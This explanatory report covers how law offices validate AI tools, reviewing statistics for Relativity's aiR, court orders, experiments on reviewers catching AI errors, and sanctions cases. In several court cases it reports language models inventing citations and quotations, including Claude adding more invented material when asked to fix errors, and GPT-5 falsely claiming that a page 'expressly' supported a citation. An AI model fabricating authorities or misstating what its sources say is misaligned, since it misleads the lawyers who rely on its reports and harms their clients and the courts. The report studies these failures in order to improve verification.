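Older TAR software learns from examples marked by people. Relativity's aiR for Review instead uses a language model, and lawyers give it written instructions about what counts as relevant. According to Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results*, the tool scores each document from 0 to 4, where 4 means "Highly Relevant", 2 means "Borderline Relevant" and 1 means "Not Relevant". It also provides reasons, quotations and a counterargument, which should help a person decide borderline cases.

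The default cut-off is 2, so borderline documents count as relevant unless the user moves a slider to 3. Relativity warns that scores can change when the tool runs again on the same documents, usually by one level. A change from 1 to 2 crosses the default cut-off, so the tool may discard a document in one run and keep it in the next. Moving the cut-off to 3 creates the same problem for documents that alternate between 2 and 3.

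The cut-off can vary by issue. In a review that Relativity describes on its website, lawyers could require a score of 3 for clear-cut issues and accept a 2 for more nuanced ones. Elsewhere, Relativity suggests sampling or escalating documents with borderline scores.

Escalation makes the most sense for this group, because a borderline score can result from weak evidence in the document or from ambiguity in the request. Suppose the other side asks for documents "concerning pricing", and hundreds of emails complaining about a competitor's prices score 2. A lawyer should decide once whether the request covers such emails and then rewrite the instructions, instead of leaving each reviewer to guess.

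Documents that the software can't process score −1. One cause is a quotation that the software can't find in the document, which happens more often with spreadsheets and PDF forms. Relativity recommends manual review if a second attempt also fails. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* leaves documents that score −1 out of the formulas for recall and elusion. If a sample has 100 relevant documents that the tool found, 10 that it missed and 20 that it couldn't process, the formula gives a recall of 91%, but counting all the relevant documents gives 77%.

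The formulas also assume that the people marking the sample are always right.

### A test of borderline documents

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of aiR with a conventional review by 24 people using Relativity's active-learning software. Both reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 of these documents and found 73 relevant. The table shows the results with 95% confidence intervals, the elusion rates calculated from them, and the hours Relativity reports.

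| | aiR | Active learning with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Elusion rate | about 1.2% | about 3.0% |
| Human time | about 18 hours | about 1,123 hours |

Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, predicted that every vendor would have these numbers on its slides within days. Cormack and Grossman, who reanalysed the data, object that the two recall figures measure different things. The conventional review counted a document only if the software selected it and a junior reviewer also marked it relevant, while aiR's selections counted without a reviewer's check.

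When the junior reviewers' decisions were final in both reviews, recall was 59.5% for aiR and 64% for active learning. When the software's decisions were final in both, recall was 88% and 97.2%. However, active learning reached 97.2% by accepting all 34,409 documents that the software had put forward, three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of them would have been relevant.

Sending a document to a person helps only if that person judges it better than the software does. The human check lowered aiR's recall from 88% to 59.5%. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so they threw out many of aiR's correct selections.

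The expert may not always have been right either. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. The overlap between the expert and the junior reviewers was 32%. In earlier studies, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 16% to 35%, and when one archivist judged the same documents twice, his two sets of judgments overlapped by 60% to 81%. A recall figure therefore partly measures how closely a tool's instructions match one person's idea of relevance.

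The treatment of borderline documents also changed the result. The 88% recall figure counts them as relevant, along with documents that produced errors, which gives aiR a 27.5% overlap with the expert. Leaving both groups out raised the overlap to 42.1%, higher than the junior reviewers', but lowered recall. Redgrave's results cover accepting or discarding the whole borderline group, but not having an expert read it, which is the option a law office would most want to know about.

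Cormack and Grossman criticise aiR for offering only these two usable cut-offs and no principled way to choose between them. They report that an older method, trained on 2,000 of the junior reviewers' decisions, did about as well and let users pick any point on the trade-off between recall and precision. They developed that method themselves, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. The dispute also concerns only one case and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has not published. The opioid litigation was in the news for years, so the model may have done better on it than it would on an obscure commercial dispute.

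### Two court orders on validation

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn planned to let aiR make the final relevance decisions on 204,444 documents, with people checking samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. In an order filed on 1 July 2026, the judge refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in LinkedIn's work. Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions, although the plaintiffs never challenged that use.

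They did challenge LinkedIn's plan to filter the documents with 25 search strings before aiR reviewed them. The judge allowed it because nobody had shown that the strings were too narrow. Such a filter can still lower recall without affecting aiR's statistics. If search terms catch 80% of the relevant documents and aiR finds 88% of those, overall recall is about 70%. Sampling only the documents that aiR discarded would not reveal this loss, so the team should also sample the documents that the search terms excluded.

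Six days later, another judge in the same district approved a very different arrangement, which both sides had agreed to, in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the parties must disclose their prompts and test a sample of the discarded documents with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. That requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. The parties expect no more than 3% of the discarded documents to be relevant, a measure known as the elusion rate.

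That limit is weaker than it looks. Redgrave's conventional review would have barely met it with a recall of 64%. In a collection where only 2% of the documents are relevant, a party could discard everything and still comply. Parties who negotiate such a protocol should therefore also set a minimum recall. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) compares the two cases and advises lawyers to ask for validation figures at the start, because a court may not order them later.

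### Whether sampling works for generated text

As mentioned earlier, Williams objects to applying statistics to generated text. He argues that it lacks three properties that make document review measurable. In document review, the task is to sort a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard for success is itself a rate.

But thousands of similar outputs are also a fixed set, and a firm can sample them just as it can sample research questions. For example, a language model generates every aiR score, and lawyers measure aiR's recall in the same way as that of older software. Williams's own list of the legal system's needs begins with failure rates for each task, which nobody could calculate if statistics did not apply to generated text.

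His second point is that finding what a memo omits means redoing the research. But a firm that wants an error rate only has to do this for a sample, and redoing 50 of 1,000 memos takes about 5% of the original work. Lawyers may then disagree about which memos are wrong. Document review has the same problem, as the low overlap between reviewers shows, and courts have accepted its statistics anyway.

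Williams is right about the third property, which limits how a firm can use an error rate. A court may find it reasonable that a party missed 8% of the relevant emails, but it won't excuse a fabricated case because the lawyer's other briefs were accurate.

Courts have also begun to apply sampling to generated material. Twigger reports that in August 2026 a federal court in California entered an order on statistical sampling of users' private prompts and the resulting outputs, in a case against the image generator Midjourney. ACEDS's *Disney v. Midjourney* explains that the film studios are suing over what the model generated, so those outputs are the evidence. The sample will show what the outputs contain, not whether a legal answer is correct.

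### Which legal tasks are repetitive enough

Sampling is useful when a tool produces many outputs from the same instructions, a person can mark each one fairly quickly, and an average error rate is relevant to the decision.

| Task | Can a sample replace reading every output? | What to sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents by relevance | Yes, if the measured recall is high enough for the case | Documents above and below the cut-off |
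| Extracting terms from similar contracts | Often, except for clauses where one error is very costly | Each type of answer separately, including "Not mentioned" |
| Answering routine research questions | No, but it shows how reliable the tool is | Whole answers, with a second search for missing authorities |
| Drafting standard letters | Only for wording that carries little risk | Letters of each type |
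| Drafting one brief or a negotiated agreement | No | Nothing, since a person has to read all of it |

Identifying privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer, needs more caution than sorting by relevance. Relativity's privilege tool is designed for high recall, so it deliberately flags too many documents, and Relativity expects people to check them. Reviewers can then sample the unflagged documents to estimate how many privileged ones would reach the other side.

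In contract review, the "Not mentioned" answers correspond to the discarded pile. Suppose a company asks 20 questions about each of its 200 confidentiality agreements and gets 4,000 answers. The tool correctly finds a clause in 1,500 cases and answers "Not mentioned" in the other 2,500. A lawyer checks a random 300 of the "Not mentioned" answers against the agreements and finds that the tool overlooked a clause in six of them, or 2%. At that rate the tool missed about 50 clauses, so its recall is about 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 99%.

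At five minutes per answer, checking the sample takes 25 hours, compared with more than 200 for all 2,500. The lawyer should also look at what the six errors have in common. If all six come from one supplier's template, she can have someone read every agreement based on that template.

Standard letters are harder to check by sampling, even though they are repetitive. Suppose a legal aid office uses a tool to write 5,000 letters telling tenants when they must respond to an eviction notice, and a sample of 300 contains three wrong dates. About 50 tenants would get a wrong date, and the sample would identify only three of them. The office can rely on sampling for the general advice in these letters, but someone should check the date in every one.

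## Experiments on how well people catch AI errors

Having someone check the date in every letter helps only if that person notices the wrong dates. The cost rule described earlier assumed that d, the share of errors a reviewer catches in the outputs she checks, is 80%. Experiments can test this assumption and measure over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary information or one's own judgement.

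### A court assistant that quotes its evidence

The most informative legal experiment concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so the court is often the only one checking whether the plaintiff has proved its claim. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. They found major defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases, and errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment in 32%.

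The team, based mainly at Stanford, built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, a language model copies relevant quotations and tables from the case file, and the software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and links its explanation to the quotations, so the reviewer can open the page they come from.

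The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students had the assistant and the others worked alone. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a 6.0% relative increase) and spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

Higher accuracy can mean that reviewers caught more defects or that they rejected fewer sound cases. The table shows these separately for the five requirements that some cases failed. The counts are derived from the paper's recall and precision figures, and the counts of wrong rejections are approximate.

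| Requirement | Defects | Caught alone | Caught with assistant | Wrong rejections alone | Wrong rejections with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and within four years | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address proved | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Outstanding balance proved | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |

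Students working alone caught 67 of the 89 defects, and those with the assistant caught 75. Six of the eight additional catches concerned a single requirement. Wrong rejections fell much more, from about 128 to about 70, so the assistant mainly helped students avoid rejecting sound cases. This matters to a plaintiff with a valid claim, but for a law office that wants to catch more errors, "6% more accurate" does not mean "6% more errors caught".

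### What users did when the assistant was wrong

The assistant gave a wrong recommendation for about 7% of the requirements. Users caught most of these mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided on the same cases. This comparison is a good test of over-reliance because it leaves out questions that people would have got wrong anyway. Worledge and colleagues found that over-reliance affected few cases per requirement but appeared across requirements. Users gained more from following correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones.

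Users also overruled correct recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, accuracy was about 88% for students alone, 93% for the assistant alone and 94% for the two together. The last two figures correspond to roughly 104 wrong recommendations and 90 wrong final decisions. If users caught more than half of the wrong recommendations, at most 52 of the final errors came from accepting one. The rest, nearly 40, must have come from overruling a correct recommendation. Human review therefore removed many errors but added almost as many, and its improvement over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

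The trial can't show how much the linked quotations helped, because no group received recommendations without them. The researchers chose quotations because earlier studies had found that free-text explanations can increase over-reliance, while evidence users can check may reduce it. The students also used the assistant for only one session. Someone who has seen it give hundreds of correct answers may stop opening the quotations. The team is planning a year-long study with the court.

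### Flagging a requirement when the evidence is inadequate

If the assistant finds inadequate evidence for a requirement, it flags the requirement for court staff. It has no "Unclear" label. For example, if a complaint states that the debtor last paid on 4 December 2022 but no sworn statement in the file supports the date, the assistant should recommend "Not Satisfied" and leave the decision to a person, even though the date may be right.

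The researchers applied the same rule when they evaluated the assistant, counting "Unclear" in the answer key as "Not Satisfied" because they wanted the tool to flag any case that needed further scrutiny. This rule suits default judgments, where the plaintiff has to supply the evidence and the defendant is not there to object.

Keeping "Unclear" as a separate label would be better in contract review. A reviewer who sees only "Not Satisfied" can't tell whether to look for a missing document, weigh two readings of a clause or reject the contract. The trial also provides little evidence about ambiguity, since the people who prepared the answer key used "Unclear" for only 11 of 8,400 judgments.

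If a student ran out of time, the experiment's website marked the unfinished requirements as satisfied. This would be dangerous in an office, where an unfinished check should count as unreviewed.

### Other experiments with law students

Most other legal experiments graded finished work. Nielsen and colleagues (2024), whose results Worledge and colleagues summarise, compared two ways of presenting legal complaints. Choi and Schwarcz (*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, 2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) ran the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis.

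Schwarcz helped lead two later trials. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) describes one that compared o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step, with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* summarises the other, from 2026.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Schwarcz, 2023 | Law students | Exams | GPT-4 or no AI | Better on simple multiple-choice questions, no gain on complex essays |
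| Nielsen and colleagues, 2024 | 206 law students | Analysing complaints | AI highlighting or AI summaries | Highlighting saved 30% of the time with no measured loss of quality; summaries alone improved neither |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | 59 law students | Legal drafting | GPT-4 or no AI | Much faster work, slight and uneven gains in quality |
| Vincent AI trial, 2025 | 127 law students | Six legal assignments | Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI | Better work on four of the six |
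| Minnesota trial, 2026 | About 100 law students | Summarising a legal rule, applying it and revising a memo | AI from the start, or only for the revision | Early users did better, even on a task without AI |

None of these results measures how often readers caught AI errors. Readers may have missed some mistakes in the highlighting even though there was "no measured loss of quality." Highlighting may have worked better than summaries because it leads the reader to the original text, while a summary is another document to check.

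The 2025 trial comes closest to measuring how well people catch AI errors. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). The rate of hallucinations was roughly the same with Vincent AI as without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). If a memo had no invented cases, the student may have removed them or the tool may not have produced any. Researchers would need to compare the tool's raw answers with the finished work to tell which.

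### Early use, late revision and missing facts

In the 2026 trial, students first had up to 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and was told to read the sources, check the output and ask follow-up questions. Their summaries were 50% to 70% better than those of students who worked without AI. Both groups then applied the rule to new facts without AI. The group that had used Gemini did better again, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

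In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones tended to get worse. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz speculated that tired students deferred too much to the AI and missed small changes in wording that made their analysis less precise. Nobody revised a memo without AI, so the trial can't show that Gemini caused the decline. Some decline is also likely by chance, because memos with unusually high first grades tend to score closer to the average the second time.

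The paper nevertheless advises lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight deadlines, as quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* That advice is sensible, and so is comparing the two versions line by line before accepting any revision.

Omissions are harder to study, because the reviewer needs some other record of what the output should contain. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that creates such a record for depositions, transcripts of sworn testimony taken before trial. A language model lists the facts in the transcript with their page and line numbers, and the software marks each one as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. The software also checks the summary's citations. In one example, a summary mentioned a "life insurance policy"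 worth $10 million, but the cited testimony supported only the amount.

The paper reports no experiment with users, so nobody knows how many omissions the prototype would help lawyers catch. The model can also leave a fact off the list, and if the summary omits the same fact, the reviewer will see no warning. The design is still promising, because the transcripts averaged about 3,760 lines and few reviewers would reread one in full for every summary.

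### Catch rates for planted errors

Direct measurements of catch rates are available only outside law. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers in the US check figures from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

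The last column below applies the catch rates to the earlier example, where a review costs $10 and an error costs $500. It shows the chance of error above which a review is worth paying for.

| Planted error | Share caught | Review pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped figure | 82% | 2.4% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | 2.6% |
| Figure that breaks one of the task's rules | 31% | 6.5% |

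The assumed 80% is therefore realistic for slips that readers can spot by comparing two numbers. It is far too high for errors they can catch only by understanding the rules, even though those rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. In contract review, the first two kinds of error resemble a misspelled name and a notice period copied from the wrong clause. The third resembles a clause that is quoted correctly but doesn't apply because of an exception elsewhere. Lawyers should do better than online workers on legal rules, but an office shouldn't assume the same catch rate for all errors.

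Reviewers who didn't understand the rules also rejected correct suggestions. The figure in one table was right, but reviewers had to know two ways of counting emissions to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it.

The researchers also tested whether extra work discourages people from reporting errors. They required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was no lower, and on a simple comparison it was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66% for the other participants.

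Legal review tables often have the same imbalance, because accepting an answer takes one click and correcting it takes several minutes. An office could reduce the imbalance by requiring reviewers to give the clause number whether they accept or correct an answer.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, though it was only £0.75. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions but were still more accurate overall. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so making a trusting reviewer more sceptical might not have the same effect.

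People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, so time spent was a poor indicator of whether they had noticed a problem.

### Experts, workload and rare errors

Online workers have little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also had experts doing realistic tasks, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the other six. This is encouraging for lawyers, but it is a comparison between studies that also differed in task difficulty. Expertise also doesn't prevent every failure of review, as the fabricated citations in filed briefs show.

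None of these experiments tested what happens when errors are rare. In the emissions study, four of the last seven suggestions were wrong. A lawyer whose tool makes one mistake in 50 answers sees far more correct output, so she may read less carefully. Ten tables are also a light workload, so the study can't show how many errors a person catches after several hours.

The Los Angeles audit gives some indication of how time pressure affects review. Six of 92 requests for default judgment had major defects, but the court rejected none of them on the requirements that the audit covered. In the trial, students without the assistant rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. They had ten minutes instead of four, but they also had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist alone may have improved accuracy. This evidence is enough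 to justify introducing one, since it would cost an office almost nothing.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Some research on judges points away from automation bias. US courts use statistical scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to appear at trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review studies of how judges respond to these scores and conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance".

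The strongest study was a randomised trial in a real court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without the scores. They may have reached many of the same decisions anyway, so the 70% figure does not show that they deferred. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool's recommendations declined over time, the opposite of what would be expected if automation bias were growing.

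Judges who overrule an algorithm's score don't necessarily make better decisions. In one study of 62 judges, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances that the score did not include. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. A reviewer who rejects an AI answer should therefore write down the fact or provision that justifies the change.

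These results may not apply to legal research tools. A risk score is a single number about a defendant whose case the judge must consider anyway, but a research memo supplies the authorities and the reasoning, so a lawyer who relies on it may never form her own view. Most of the scores also come from older statistical methods, and people may respond differently to fluent text.

### Checking habits, graded by the evidence

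The grades below apply to catching errors, not to speed or writing quality.

| Habit | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source first | Moderate | Linked quotations were part of the assistant that improved accuracy, but nobody tested the order of reading |
| Search separately for omissions | Strong in logic, untested with people | A missing case or clause leaves nothing in the output to check |
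| Seed known errors | Moderate for measuring reviewers, weak for making them careful | Planted errors produced the catch rates for emissions data; early errors did not improve later checking |
| Vary the reviewer | Weak | Sceptical people caught more errors, but no trial tested rotation or a second reviewer |
| Write a provisional answer first | Weak | None of these trials compared it with seeing the AI's answer first |

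A lawyer checking a notice period should read the clause and its definitions before the tool's explanation. For a research answer, she should read the cited page first. A confident explanation is then less likely to influence how she reads the text. Such explanations can be wrong. GPT-5, for example, produced claims that a page "expressly" supported a citation when it did not.

The lawyer should search separately for omissions, starting from the legal question and without using the tool's answer or its list of cases. She can use another database, follow later decisions in a citator or read the other side's brief. In a contract, she can search for synonyms and read the schedules.

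**A lawyer can write a provisional answer first**, with the AI column hidden. One line is enough, such as "Yes, clause 6". If the tool disagrees, the lawyer has a reason to look again. The closest evidence is discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested software designed to reduce over-reliance by showing evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation. About 63% of participants looked at both sides in every round, but their thinking did not differ noticeably from that of the other groups. In the Minnesota trial, writing their own memo first did not protect the strong students from a worse revision. Because this step takes time, it is best reserved for points where a mistake would be expensive.

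A second reviewer should not see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same suggestion influenced both. If two people each catch 31% of rule errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 52%. If both misunderstand the same rule, the second will miss the same errors. Somebody who knows that area of law is therefore a better choice than whoever is free.

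**Seed known errors.** An office can use this to estimate its own catch rate:

1. A colleague puts 20 errors into internal copies of AI answers and keeps a list of them. They should include wrong exceptions and missing authorities as well as wrong dates.
2. The reviewer checks these answers with her ordinary work. She knows that the office does this, but not when.
3. The colleague counts how many of the 20 she caught, shows her the rest and removes them all.

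If the reviewer catches 12 of the 20 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. If she also finds nine real errors in the same batch, a 60% catch rate implies that the batch probably had about 15, so six may remain. This calculation works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, but people tend to plant obvious ones. The office should also calculate separate rates for simple slips and legal mistakes once it has enough of each.

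Planting errors may not make people more careful. In the emissions study, participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start did no better afterwards than those who saw three correct ones. But nobody told the first group that the suggestions were wrong, so feedback might have helped. The student survey by John and colleagues can't show whether seeing errors makes people more careful. The office should never plant errors in a document that is about to go to a client or a court, because any error left in would do the harm the exercise is meant to prevent.

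## Court cases, surveys and professional rules

Court orders describe errors that reached a judge. Judges often question lawyers about how they prepared a faulty filing, so the orders can show where a safeguard failed. They can't show how often safeguards fail, because errors caught before filing don't lead to orders. Experiments can measure how often reviewers catch errors.

### Three rounds of AI review

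In a New York trademark case in June 2025, Steven Feldman, a solo lawyer, filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla recorded his sworn explanation in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026). He said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research tool with some AI features. He then ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through a cite checker from Paxton AI, and used AI to check it once more. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He said he had no time to go to a bar association library that offered Westlaw and Lexis.

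Failla accepted that AI had invented the cases, but she rejected as incoherent his claim that the automated check had introduced errors that he mistook for corrections. The case is therefore poor evidence about the checkers. They may have missed the invented cases or added some, and the three rounds may not have happened as he described.

Judge Failla held that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 of the federal court rules even if his whole account were accurate, because he had submitted cases without reading them. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it.

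His next two filings also had false citations. One took a quotation from an article about a real decision and attributed it to the decision itself. The other cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" at page 49 of volume 908 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. That page is part of an opinion in a criminal appeal, so looking it up would have exposed the mistake. The opposing brief cited the correct *Himmelstein* decision on the pages he was answering.

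Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, so the client lost without a decision on its arguments. She relied heavily on his repeated filings after warnings, and one bad citation would not usually lead to this penalty. In October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had found and reported the errors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

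### A correction that nobody checked

In a Louisiana injury case, the plaintiff's lawyer, Paul Wilkins, had Claude draft a brief, and a law clerk found that some of the quotations were invented. Wilkins asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. That version contained more invented material, according to the May 2026 order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026).

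In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC* (Edwards, 2026), the judge found the citation errors himself. He looked up a decision cited for a rule about earlier settlements and found nothing in it on the subject. He then checked the other citations. One quotation had "policy" where the decision has "purpose", and another had "tortfeasor" where the court wrote "defendant". A reader could easily miss such small changes, but an exact text search would find them.

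Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course about AI in legal practice, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported. Wilkins promised that "a human with a law degree" would check every citation and quotation before he filed anything else.

That promise puts the check at the right point. A check covers only the version the checker read, and any later change can undo it. Changes made by a language model are especially risky because the model may alter a correct quotation while repairing a false one. If there is no time for a second full check, an office should compare the two versions with ordinary software that shows every changed word, rather than rely on the model's own list of changes, and check each citation and quotation that differs.

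### A policy that required meticulous review

Goldberg Segalla, a firm of about 440 lawyers, relied on an invented decision in a court filing despite its written rules on AI and the several partners on the case. The firm was defending the Chicago Housing Authority, which had lost a $24 million verdict over lead paint. The firm's post-trial motion cited the nonexistent *Mack v. Anderson* as authority on the trial's main evidence dispute. Cushing (2025), in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, traced how the citation got into the motion.

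A partner used ChatGPT for research and did not check the result. She told the judge she expected other partners to review her draft. Larry Mason, the lead partner, signed the motion. He said he had read it for typing errors and for facts from the trial, but that nobody expected him to check 58 cited cases. He had relied on a colleague who specialised in appeals. According to the firm, an assistant filed each finished document from a template that already held Mason's electronic signature.

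The dates are instructive:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The firm files a document with miscited cases or false quotations, while its policy bans AI without prior approval |
| 6 February | It files another, which also cites an invented case |
| 12 March | A new policy allows AI but requires lawyers to review its output "meticulously" |
| 17 March | The firm files the post-trial motion that cites *Mack* |
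| 20 May | The opposing lawyers report that they cannot find *Mack* |

Both policies failed, and the ban may also have done some harm. Mason argued that because the firm prohibited AI, he had no reason to suspect an invented case, but the ban was no longer in force when he signed the motion.

He also repeatedly told the judge that only one case was at issue. The opposing lawyers then listed fourteen places in the motion where a cited decision did not support the claim. The firm blamed AI for only two invented cases across its three filings. If that is right, people made the remaining mistakes, and no AI policy would have prevented them. A rule requiring someone to read every cited case would have covered both the AI mistakes and the human ones.

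The judge ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Cushing considered the original mistake less serious than the lawyers' conduct after they had time to find and disclose the errors. An office that finds one false citation should therefore check the rest of that filing, and related filings, before it tells a court how many false citations there are.

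Written policies have failed elsewhere too. In the Illinois bankruptcy case *In re Martin*, the firm had banned AI for legal research, and the lead lawyer did not review the citations because nothing looked wrong with them, according to Ropes & Gray. Williams reports that in a Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the firm's policy required independent verification, but a lawyer filed hallucinations anyway. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Sanctioned Over AI Use on Both Sides in Federal Case* (2026) reported that the judge in what appears to be the same case penalised the lawyers on both sides. She criticised local lawyers' practice of putting their names to a colleague's filing as a "rubberstamp".

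Large firms can make these errors too. The National Law Review (2026) describes *In re Jackson Hospital & Clinic*, in which a lawyer at one of the largest US firms filed invented quotations. After the court pointed out that her sources did not support her, she filed a request for reconsideration that contained more invented quotations. The firm paid over $55,000 of its opponents' legal fees. The article does not describe the firm's controls, so it is unclear which one failed.

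The Illinois firm's rule required review but let each lawyer assume that a colleague had done it. An office can easily close this gap with a list that has one line per citation, showing who opened the decision and when. Such a list would have shown which decisions nobody had opened before anyone signed. People can tick the list without reading the decisions, as they can with the green cells in a review table, so the office should sometimes recheck a few lines.

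### Four AI tools and no lawyer

People without a lawyer often can't pay for a legal database, and asking several chatbots may look like a free alternative. In August 2026 a federal court in Connecticut decided *Booker v. U.S. Bank*, in which a self-represented man had consulted four AI platforms. His filing still had four invented citations and several false quotations, according to Mondaq (2026). The article concludes that the tools "compounded the problem", but it does not establish whether he used them to draft, to check each other's answers or both. Consulting four tools did not prevent the errors, but the case can't show whether using one would have been better.

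In a similar case that week, the same court fined a lawyer $3,500 and referred him to the state bar. He had used three AI tools, and his filing contained four false quotations and four misrepresented holdings.

The duty to check also applies to people without a lawyer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Notice to Counsel and Litigants Regarding AI* warns that Rule 11 applies fully to them. Judges may be more lenient about the penalty. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 New York state cases in a year, six of them with self-represented parties, and found no large fines for non-lawyers. But a lenient judge will still disregard an invented case, which may leave the party's argument without support.

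Failla's order contains a rule that a lawyer who can't verify a citation should not use it. Someone without a lawyer can apply this rule without a subscription by searching for each case in a free database, reading the passage, and deleting every citation that the search does not turn up. Free US databases have gaps, so this will sometimes remove a genuine case, but that is usually better than filing an invented one.

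### What Charlotin's database counts

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected court decisions about AI hallucinations since April 2023. His database held about 1,600 cases in mid-June 2026, according to The Straits Times, and 1,870 on 11 August, according to Mondaq. Williams gives the highest published figure, more than 2,293, but does not date it. At the summer's pace of nearly five new cases a day, the database would have reached that number in about November.

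The count is incomplete and is not a failure rate. Members of the public contribute cases, so countries where lawyers know about the project are probably better represented. In June, the United States accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases (70%), Canada for 173 and Britain for 59. These figures partly reflect how many lawsuits each country has and how easily people can search its court records.

The database also misses any hallucination that nobody notices, no court mentions, or no contributor reports. In *Flycatcher* and *Jordan*, another party's lawyers noticed the hallucinations, and in *Brooks* the judge did. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the opposing party accused a federal prosecutor of misstating precedent, and the court found that he had cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295.

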